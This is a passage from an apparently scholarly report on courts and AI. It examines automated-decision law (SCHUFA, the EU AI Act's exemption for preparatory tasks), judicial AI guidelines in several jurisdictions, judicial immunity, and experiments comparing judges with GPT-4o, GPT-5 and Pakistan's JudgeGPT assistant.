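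The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automatic because it was profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. It significantly affected the woman because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank made a decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know the formula.

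Article 22 makes exceptions for such scores where a contract requires the automated decision, where the person explicitly consents, or where legislation authorises it and provides safeguards.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a system much like Poland's profiling of the unemployed. The Austrian employment service wanted software to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. A lower court had allowed the plan because advisers would make the final decision. The higher court set that judgment aside because the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it decisively guided the advisers. The lower court therefore had to establish how advisers would use it.

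*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

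*SCHUFA* sets no percentage above which a person counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The Polish clerks, who hardly ever changed a computed profile, would probably meet the standard. Dane County is a harder case, because the judge's decisions matched most of the recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. An agreement rate is better evidence of reliance in lending, where a bank may know little about an applicant beyond the score, than in a courtroom, where the judge also hears from two lawyers.

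European criminal courts would not apply Article 22 to the burglary defendant, because a separate EU directive covers personal data in criminal cases. The directive has a similar ban on solely automated decisions, but *SCHUFA* did not settle whether the "draws strongly" test applies there too.

### The EU AI Act and preparatory tasks

The EU AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems by their intended use, so its duties begin before a judge decides anything. It classes systems as high-risk if they are meant to assist a court in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. A tool that finds cases on electronic monitoring fits this description, even though the judge makes the ruling. The category excludes purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from published judgments.

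Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime, though a research tool that makes no assessment of a person may fall outside its Article 22.

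The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is open to a system that does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
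- It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, so it can't free a bail risk score from the high-risk duties. Providers of search tools and summarisers can often claim it. The provider makes the first assessment of whether its product qualifies, and must document that assessment and show it to the authorities on request. If the product qualifies, the people affected also lose a right under the Act to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them, because that right covers only high-risk systems.

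The Act exempts tasks that only prepare for an assessment because, according to its preamble, the possible impact of their output on that assessment is "very low". The preamble's examples include indexing, searching, processing text and speech, and translating documents.

Studies of earlier stages in the process give little support for this premise as a general rule. Mart found that the choice of database changes which precedents a search returns, and the High Court judges in the Irish experiment cited cases more often when those cases were easier to find. Neither study shows that these effects changed who won, but they are reason enough to require a provider to test whether "very low" is accurate rather than assume it.

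A rough calculation shows what a test would have to measure. Take 1,000 bail motions, of which 100 include a document that excuses a missed court date. Suppose the assistant omits that document 29 per cent of the time, as in the earlier invented example, half the judges find it anyway, and it would have changed the order in a third of the remaining cases. The number of changed orders is

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.29 × 0.50 × 0.33 ≈ 5.

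A provider might call 5 in 1,000 immaterial, but it may determine whether the defendants concerned go home or to jail, and the Act's test refers to harm to fundamental rights. The provider also can't calculate the result alone, because it can measure how often its product omits a document, but the other figures depend on how judges read and decide.

The premise is much more plausible for some tasks than for others. Removing duplicate files leaves the judge with all the material, and correcting the wording of a finished ruling happens after the judge has decided. A summary, however, leaves out material before the judge decides. The exemption for systems that detect departures from earlier patterns is also doubtful, because deviation alerts like China's can influence judges even if they are issued only after the decision.

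### What courts tell their own judges

Courts have also written rules for judges, nearly all of which start from the principle that AI may assist a judge but may not decide. The rules differ mainly in what counts as assistance. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024), for example, are meant to keep judges from delegating decisions to AI while encouraging its safe and effective use.

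Quebec's four levels of court adopted much more detailed guidelines on 31 August 2026. Five months earlier, the newspaper La Presse had reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The guidelines are recommendations, set out in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or drafting the reasons for a decision. They also advise against any use that has the purpose *or the effect* of determining the outcome or interpreting the relevance of facts. In principle this covers unintended influence, which most rules ignore, but a judge can't know the effect of an AI summary before reading it.

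Quebec's guidelines allow AI to help with descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a form the judge can check against the source. Only the judge may carry out normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

This distinction identifies the right problem, but an ordinary summary can't maintain it. Any text shorter than its source omits something, and choosing what to omit is a judgment about relevance. Merlin's account of curbside voting, for example, left out the waits of more than 45 minutes without drawing any conclusion about them. A full index of who testified about what, and when, would come closer to descriptive selection, as would a search for every mention of "hospital" in a file.

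Judges should also not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a current case, or confidential or identifiable data. According to a checklist in the annex, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. The Superior Court of Québec (2026) had just finished testing nine specialised AI agents, including one for legislative research, with 22 volunteer judges, but the guidelines state that no court-approved tool is available yet.

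In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger criticises the guidelines for listing prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. That criticism is fair of most of the text but not of the checklist, which includes questions on whether judges worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. These questions directly address anchoring, but the courts made the checklist optional and gave it no normative force.

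The judiciary in England and Wales is more willing to use AI. In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026), it promises a "cautious but positive" approach. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, the statement prohibits AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools. Pilots have covered summaries, chronologies and document analysis. A steering group under the lead judge for AI will assess new uses before they begin.

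The statement's main safeguard is that the judge must review, verify and approve every output (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). That does little to reveal what a summary leaves out. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does more by requiring judges always to read the underlying documents. It doesn't specify whether they should read them before or after the summary, although a judge who reads the summary first may look mainly for what it mentions.

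The same guidance says AI could be useful for summarising but does not recommend it for legal research or legal analysis, because chatbots are a poor way to find new information and public ones don't produce convincing analysis. These objections are about quality, so they weaken as models improve, and the guidance is already more than a year old. Discretion flattening, however, would get worse with better models.

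In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy that forbids judges in the state's lower courts to use AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments. They may use approved tools for tasks such as research and translation, as long as people check the results.

The US federal courts' interim guidance, also from July 2025, permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and recommends independent checking. It leaves individual courts to set their own policies, which fits the American approach that *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes as fragmented. Binding rules may be some way off. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that a broader federal effort to write rules for AI is close to being shelved.

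| Courts | Preparatory uses allowed | Uses ruled out or discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Descriptive summaries, chronologies of facts the judge has identified, searches within a given document, language editing except of draft judgments | Legal reasoning, assessing evidence, judging relevance, drafting reasons |
| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative work; pilots of chronologies and document analysis | Legal research on unfamiliar points, legal analysis, determining outcomes |
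| Kerala | Research and translation with approved tools and human checks | Findings, relief, orders and judgments |
| US federal courts | General use and experimentation, with checking | Delegating core judicial functions |

Courts have different rules on using AI for legal research. Kerala and the US federal courts allow it with checks. The Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia also accepts AI as a research aid, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. England advises against it, and Quebec allows it only for searches within documents the judge supplies. All these courts are trying to protect the judge's decision, but they disagree about whether that decision includes choosing which precedents the judge reads.

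### Immunity and the remedies that remain

In the United States, someone who sues a judge on the suspicion that software decided their case will almost certainly lose. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada family court judge Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" and had delegated all of her decision-making. He argued that a ruling without human thought was not a judicial act, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits should not apply.

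On 12 August 2026, a federal court dismissed a case alleging that a judge had delegated a ruling entirely to AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, quotes the court's reasoning. Courts identify a judicial act by asking, for example, whether it is a normal judicial function and whether it concerned a case before the judge. Issuing a ruling in a pending case plainly meets that description, so the judge was immune regardless of how he or she produced the ruling, even if the allegation was true.

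Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports that allegation. The ruling also leaves open whether a judge may lawfully use AI in this way, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes. Immunity protects the judge from a lawsuit but doesn't make the judge's order correct. Immunity is justified because without it, anyone who lost a case could sue the judge, and judges might start favouring whichever party was likelier to sue.

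The losing party can still appeal, but an appeal court normally works from the case record, which will not include a summary the judge read in chambers. The court also gives trial judges considerable latitude in discretionary decisions. If monitoring and supervised release are both reasonable, it will usually uphold either one, whatever led the judge to choose it.

A party can also ask the judge to withdraw a ruling. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, for the other. A complaint to a judicial conduct body may lead to discipline for improper delegation, but it does not change the ruling.

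A Quebec case is more useful to someone who objects to how a decision was made, although it concerned an arbitrator. A care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health agency, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because notice of the dispute came too late. The home and its association asked a court to annul the award, arguing in part that the arbitrator had delegated some of his decision to generative AI.

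In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan could not review whether the arbitrator was right. But the parties had chosen that arbitrator, so they were entitled to his own decision. Sheehan also stressed that writing reasons helps the writer, and quoted an earlier appeal ruling that people who judge cases often discover, while trying to justify a first impression, that it was wrong. Someone who signs a finished draft does not get that chance to notice a mistake.

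The rule against delegation allows some help. Sheehan accepted the use of researchers, clerks and translators, as well as conversations with colleagues, provided the decision-maker remains responsible for the reasons. To annul an award, a court must find a significant breach of procedure, then weigh how the breach affected the integrity of the process and the award. This test, unlike the one for immunity, depends directly on what shaped the decision.

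But the parties learned of the problem only because the award cited authorities that did not exist. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reports that these authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. If the citations had been real, the parties would probably have had nothing to complain about, even if AI had supplied the same conclusion. Better models invent fewer authorities, so this kind of evidence will become rarer without any decline in the models' influence. Other evidence is hard to get because, under the English guidance, judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, and Quebec protects the secrecy of deliberations.

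The most useful remedy may therefore be a fresh decision that requires no proof of what influenced the first. Federal bail law provides one. If a magistrate judge detains the burglary defendant, the defence can ask a district judge to revoke the order, who will generally consider the matter anew. The second judge may notice the hospital record the first never saw, unless both judges rely on a summary from the same assistant.

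## What human judgment contributes

A fresh decision by a second judge is worth having only if that judge adds something the software did not. Court policies on AI seldom specify what that is. Most require a human to make the final decision, on the assumption that this ensures human judgment.

### The argument from final authority

The reasoning behind such policies has three steps:

1. A judge or official may reject whatever the tool produces.
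2. Whoever may reject an output makes the decision.
3. If a human makes the decision, human judgment survives.

If all of this is true, software cannot displace human judgment as long as a human keeps final authority.

Judges can usually reject what a tool produces, but they can't object to the omission of a hospital record that they don't know exists.

Rejecting a tool's proposal may also have consequences for the judge or official. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan for disputes over unemployment benefits. An AI tool would recommend a ruling based on the hearing transcript and documents, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the recommended ruling or, if they disagreed with it, revise it. If they revised it, the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

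Nevada's referees could reject any recommendation. But a person can read only about 1,200 words in five minutes, and the transcript of a half-hour hearing is roughly 4,500 words long. A referee who had conducted the hearing might remember enough to disagree, but anyone else would have little basis for doing so.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a way to describe the referee's position. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate studies several projects and proposes one to a superior, who may overrule the proposal. The superior can study the projects too, but this takes effort. If she learns enough, she chooses the best project by her own standards, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she learns nothing, she does best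 to approve the proposal, because she would risk picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

A judge with a recommendation tool resembles the superior. Whoever configured the tool resembles the subordinate. Write *E* for the chance that the judge learns enough about a case to decide it independently, and *e* for the chance that the tool produces a usable proposal. Write *α* for the value of that proposal by the judge's own standards, where the best possible order is worth 1. The average value of the judge's decisions is then

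*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*,

and the tool's proposal settles the case with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose effort *E* lowers the judge's utility by ½*E*². The judge's best choice is then *E* = 1 − *eα*, so the judge puts in less effort as the tool improves. If *α* is 0.8 and the probability *e* that the tool produces a usable proposal is 0.5, the judge chooses an *E* of 0.6, and the tool's proposal determines the outcome in 20 per cent of cases. If *e* rises to 0.9, *E* falls to 0.28 and that share rises to 65 per cent.

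The judge in this example now decides independently in 28 per cent of cases instead of 60 per cent, with the same formal powers as before. The judge is neither lazy nor gullible, and the average value of the decisions rises slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80, for less than half the effort.

Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also shift real authority towards subordinates. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve the thesis if they get involved only after receiving it. A judge who first looks at a case when the draft ruling arrives is in much the same position.

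The model is crude because the superior in it learns either everything or nothing. A real judge may spot a bad proposal after hearing two lawyers argue for a minute. The power to reject a tool's output can also influence the tool's design, even when people seldom use that power. ICE, for example, adjusted its software to reduce overrides. Still, a person who lacks the information to disagree has only formal authority, so being allowed to reject an output does not guarantee control over the decision.

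Whether a human decision preserves human judgment depends on what counts as human judgment. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that every machine-learning tool already involves a good deal of human judgment, because people choose the type of model, select and label the data, and adjust the results. If any human involvement were enough, every tool would qualify. Huq therefore thinks that a demand for a human decision makes sense only if it requires someone to exercise judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. What the reviewer can still contribute at that point depends on what the review is supposed to add.

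### Facts the tool does not have

A judge may know something that nobody entered into the system. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until a conscientious official looked into the result.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* provides more systematic evidence from 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, the researchers generated all the simple decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. In about 18 per cent of all decisions, every one of the magistrate's trees predicted the wrong outcome.

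The researchers read the records of 100 such cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or had heard that a defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, one man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. The magistrate granted a personal bond, which requires no payment, only to the first man.

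The study treats all these cases as noise because they obscure the rule that each magistrate normally follows. But in many of them, the magistrate did what people hope a human judge will do. The share of decisions that depended on such knowledge must be lower than 18 per cent, since some of the mismatches were clerical.

Extra facts help only if judges use them well, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study predicted misconduct less accurately than the tool when they overrode it. A court that lets judges depart from a score gets the noise that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as well as the extra facts. Agencies can add some of the missing facts to the data, such as charges in a neighbouring county, but not a detail that somebody first mentions at the hearing.

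What human judgment contributes depends heavily on how the judge learns about the case. Harris County's magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, so they had sources besides the database. A judge who works only from a tool's summary has no facts that the tool lacks, and probably has fewer than the tool does.

### Weighing values that data do not settle

The choice between electronic monitoring and supervised release depends on how much weight to give to reducing risk, which past cases can't settle. On this account, the judge contributes by deciding how much a person's liberty should count against the safety of others.

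Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, call discretionary moral judgment of this kind "equitable justice". They contrast it with "codified justice", which puts standardisation above discretion, and they expect AI to encourage a shift towards codified justice. AI offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, which may lead lawyers and the public to value those qualities more. If so, courts would have a further reason to buy AI, and equitable justice could decline without anyone deciding to abandon it.

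Judges may not be the right people to weigh these values. A legislature can debate how much risk justifies detention, vote on the answer in public and apply it to everyone. A judge who sets the weight privately, case by case, may treat two similar defendants differently and never have to justify it. This is a good reason for legislatures to settle as much as they can. But as Hart's toy car example shows, somebody has to decide the cases that lawmakers did not foresee. And in practice, when judges don't weigh these values, a county office or a vendor often chooses a cut-off that few voters know about.

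When a tool has shortened the list of possible orders, a judge can still weigh liberty against safety, but only in choosing among the orders that remain. If the screen shows only monitoring and detention, the judge can decide which is the better restriction but may never ask whether a serious restriction is justified. The tool may also influence how the judge weighs the two values, as risk scores seem to have influenced people's weighing in Green and Chen's loan experiment.

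### Mercy, and judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people should be judged by someone who could one day be in their position, a condition they call role-reversibility. They argue that it leads judges to think "there but for the grace of god" and makes judgment a form of self-rule, because those who judge live under the same law as those they judge. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversible judgment is the criminal jury.

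*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that some decisions should stay with humans even if machines become better by every measure of results. It also argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A program could be lenient to defendants who meet certain conditions, but mercy, as usually understood, requires someone who could lawfully impose the full penalty and chooses not to.

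Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If its purpose is to discourage cruelty by reminding judges that they could suffer the same treatment, for example, a machine with no inclination to cruelty might not need the reminder. This reply works only if role-reversibility is a means to something else, so anyone who thinks that being judged by an equal is valuable in itself will reject it. They would still have to explain how much the possibility of reversal matters when a well-paid judge is very unlikely to face a burglary charge.

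Huq instead objects that mercy is a favour no one can claim as of right, so it can't support a right to a human decision. Mercy has also become rare in criminal justice, and Huq doubts that algorithms are the place to begin reviving it. This argument is convincing about individual rights, but a legal system can have good reason to leave room for mercy even if no defendant may demand it, just as a constitution can provide for pardons.

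A fixed menu is particularly damaging to mercy and to fairness in unusual cases, because the most suitable order may be one that nobody listed. Suppose the burglary defendant's hospital record shows that he needs dialysis three times a week. The judge might order supervised release with check-ins at the clinic, since the defendant has to be there anyway. This would be lawful, but software that offers only office visits and telephone calls cannot record it. Even a judge who fully imagines being in the defendant's place may have no way to enter the order that this suggests.

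### Reasons and responsibility

A person sent to jail can reasonably expect an explanation from someone answerable for the decision. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, argue that judges owe much of their standing to controlling what counts as knowledge in court and giving reasons for their rulings. If judges rely on opaque systems or no longer need to explain themselves clearly, the dignity of their office and the perceived legitimacy of the courts suffer. This dignity differs from the kind every human being has, which Tamez and Symons think no technology can reduce.

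Huq doubts that the people affected always gain much from a human decision. Someone who goes before an overworked official may have their failings aired in public and then hear a hasty verdict from a person who dislikes them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. Human minds are opaque too, and another program may explain an algorithm's result better than a human reviewer can. Adam-Prassl (2026) is similarly negative in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He considers several purposes of the right in European law, from accuracy to dignity, and thinks it has failed at all of them. He thinks the law should find ways to foster human agency that do not depend only on a human in the loop.

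Written reasons also may not reveal what influenced the judge. The judges who gave longer sentences on a form marked "years" are unlikely to have listed the form among their reasons. But even incomplete reasons are useful. They give an appeal court something to test, they make it awkward for the judge to decide the next similar case differently, and the effort of writing them can expose a mistake, as Judge Sheehan stressed in the Quebec arbitration case. A machine can produce reasons of the same quality, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out of office.

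A judge who signs an order remains formally responsible for it, almost regardless of what a tool does. But a tool can weaken the judge's ability to explain the order honestly. If the defence lawyer asks why supervised release would not have been enough, a judge who signed a draft without considering that option can only make up a reason afterwards.

### The case for less discretion

These accounts describe judges at their best. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, links the appeal of automation to the bias and arbitrariness that keep emerging in legal systems. In Harris County, the researchers found inconsistency when they compared similar cases. A magistrate's decisions matched that magistrate's other decisions 76 per cent of the time, but matched another magistrate's only about 55 per cent of the time.

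The 55 per cent agreement between magistrates presumably comes from cases with more evenly divided outcomes than usual. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, and two people refusing at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The cases also matched only on recorded facts, so unrecorded differences could explain some of the disagreement. But such differences should also affect comparisons within one magistrate's work, where agreement was 76 per cent, so the gap is good evidence that the magistrates themselves differ.

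Some of the differences follow a clear pattern. Models of two magistrates' decisions gave opposite predictions for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Whether a defendant was African American was among the 15 most important predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates, although this doesn't prove that race caused any decision. If a young defendant's freedom depends on which magistrate is on duty, it is hard to defend the difference as mercy or as a careful weighing of values. A shared rule, or a tool that every magistrate must follow, would treat the defendant the same way whoever was on duty.

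People can also insist on human judgment when it clearly does worse. Huq recounts how, in 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to stop using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer defective pipes. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses Huq's lesson from such cases, that people should insist on better decisions whether humans or machines make them.

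*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises the argument that machines will improve human decisions because those decisions are flawed. It argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. At the very least, evidence that humans do badly at a task does not show that a machine would do better. Nobody can check a bail order the way Flint could check its tool's predictions, by digging up a pipe.

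Equal treatment also isn't enough to make decisions fair. ICE's New York office became much more consistent once it detained nearly everyone. Narrowing discretion makes decisions fairer if the remaining options suit the cases they cover, but otherwise it repeats the same mistake across those cases.

### Language models and federal judges on the same cases

Two recent experiments compare judges with language models directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges and 91 law students. In the appeal, a court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes committed by an army he supported. He argued that he was not guilty because he had not specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

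Each participant received a precedent that either rejected or accepted this argument. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or mocked the court. The researchers considered this difference legally irrelevant, although a judge might think that remorse is evidence of the defendant's earlier state of mind. The table shows the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences between groups.

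| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character. The judges did roughly the reverse. When precedent supported conviction, they upheld the conviction every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40 per cent of the time for the sympathetic one. Each percentage for the judges represents ten people or fewer, so the exact figures mean little. GPT-4o also often departed from precedent, upholding about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent called for reversing.

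None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they decided, perhaps because they had only an hour. GPT-4o made no such mistakes. These results weaken the claim that people give the true reasons for their decisions.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges, its output stated that the defendant's later good deeds did not reduce his guilt. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, it produced policy arguments for the same result. They suspect that the model learned the official story of judging, in which judges only apply the law, from its training texts.

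The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger had suffered injuries worth $750,000 in a car accident. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Courts in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Courts in South Dakota apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to mean the state where both parties had lived.

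In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave it 52 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, while some older models did no better than the judges. The companies have since released stronger models, so perfect scores on a test like this are probably no longer remarkable.

How to read the judges' score depends heavily on the legal standard. If each version of the case counts equally, judges gave the designers' answer about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's fixed rule and 45 per cent under South Dakota's flexible standard. The departures from the Wyoming rule look like plain errors or disobedience. They all favoured the more sympathetic party, although the groups were tiny and the experiment as a whole found no significant effect of sympathy.

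The South Dakota departures may not be errors. Posner and Saran think the state's law lets a judge consider several connections, including where the accident happened. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. Judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages, which they applied in 31 per cent of cases although the designers' answers required it in 46 per cent. A flexible standard may have let them avoid what they saw as an injustice without breaking the law.

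### Why both sides cite these results

Formalists, who think judges should apply the law and leave its consequences to lawmakers, can point to GPT-5's perfect score. They can also cite research on bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. According to Posner and Saran, the researchers estimated that a predictive model could reduce jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, partly because judges were considering factors the law excluded.

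Legal realists can accept all of these findings and draw the opposite conclusion. In their view, judges depart from rules to prevent unjust results, which makes the law more acceptable to the public. Posner and Saran lean toward this view. They argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and few people would prefer students as judges. The experiment does not establish this, because it tested little besides following precedent. Students could be better than judges at that and worse at everything else that judging requires.

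Both sides of the same dispute can cite the Harris County study. The researchers first removed the 18 per cent of cases that no good model could predict. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree then matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions, which is about 70 per cent of all decisions. A supporter of codified justice can infer that little would be lost by writing the rules down and making them uniform. A defender of discretion can reply that the removed cases are the ones that most needed a judge.

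More data of this kind will not settle the disagreement, because the two sides count different things as mistakes. They could agree about Wyoming, where the law required one answer. In South Dakota, if Posner and Saran read its law correctly, a judge could lawfully choose either state's law in some of these cases, but GPT-5 chose the same one every time. If judges followed its recommendations, each would get a competent, lawful answer, but similar cases would all be decided the same way, and the flexible standard would come to work like a fixed rule.

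## Ways to keep the full range of options in view

A court that gives its judges a tool like GPT-5 may still want them to use the discretion that a flexible standard allows. Judges and scholars have proposed several safeguards, but one that prevents a tool from narrowing judges' options in one way may not prevent it from narrowing them in another. Of these safeguards, training is supported by the largest experiment.

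### Training judges to use an assistant

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judiciary. Together with the judiciary they built JudgeGPT, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. For each question it searched 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gave the model the ten best-matching passages. The researchers randomly assigned the judges, who had volunteered, to three groups:

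- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it. They attended six 90-minute evening lectures and practised research, summarising, drafting and checking answers against sources.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and did not get JudgeGPT.

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges who took the general course. The judges with targeted training also used a larger share of their requests for editing and summarising, and a smaller share for open legal questions, which the lecturers had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

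This shift protects judges more from false statements of law than from having their options narrowed. Editing carries little risk of either, because a judge who asks for better wording has usually already decided. Summarising can still narrow the options a judge sees, because the course's main remedy, checking answers against their sources, does little to reveal omissions.

### How often judges handed over the decision

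Mehmood and colleagues also sorted the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT by task. The table shows the average share of each task among the 805 judges with usable logs.

| What the judge asked for | Average share of conversations |
|---|---|
| An answer to a general legal question | 39.7% |
| Improvements to existing text | 16.7% |
| New text, such as a draft order | 15.2% |
| Statutes or precedents | 11.8% |
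| The right ruling in a specific case | 7.8% |
| A summary of a document, or answers about it | 4.2% |
| A critique of legal reasoning | 1.5% |
| Translation, personal or other uses | 3.1% |

In about one conversation in thirteen, the user asked for the ruling itself. In one of these, a judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" On average, 18 per cent of conversations fell into a broader category of requests to decide the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. In one example, the user asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

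The median share of requests for a ruling was just under 1 per cent, so a minority of judges made most of these requests, but at least half of the judges had made one. In the survey of American federal judges, only 4.5 per cent reported using AI to inform decisions. This difference may be real, because the Pakistani judges had volunteered for a course and worked under much heavier caseloads. Judges may also under-report this use, or not think of it as using AI to decide.

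The logs do not show whether judges followed the answers. Some may have already decided and wanted to test their view. Targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to settle the outcome before asking for the text, which is a good sign, but it also increased total use. Suppose a judge hands over substantive work in 18 per cent of 50 prompts, or 9 prompts. If training halves that share but raises the total to 200 prompts, the judge hands over substantive work in 18.

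### What resolution and appeal rates leave out

By spring 2024, 20 per cent of judges in the study's median district had received the targeted training. Courts in such a district resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year than they would have with no trained judges, which is 6.3 per cent of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent.

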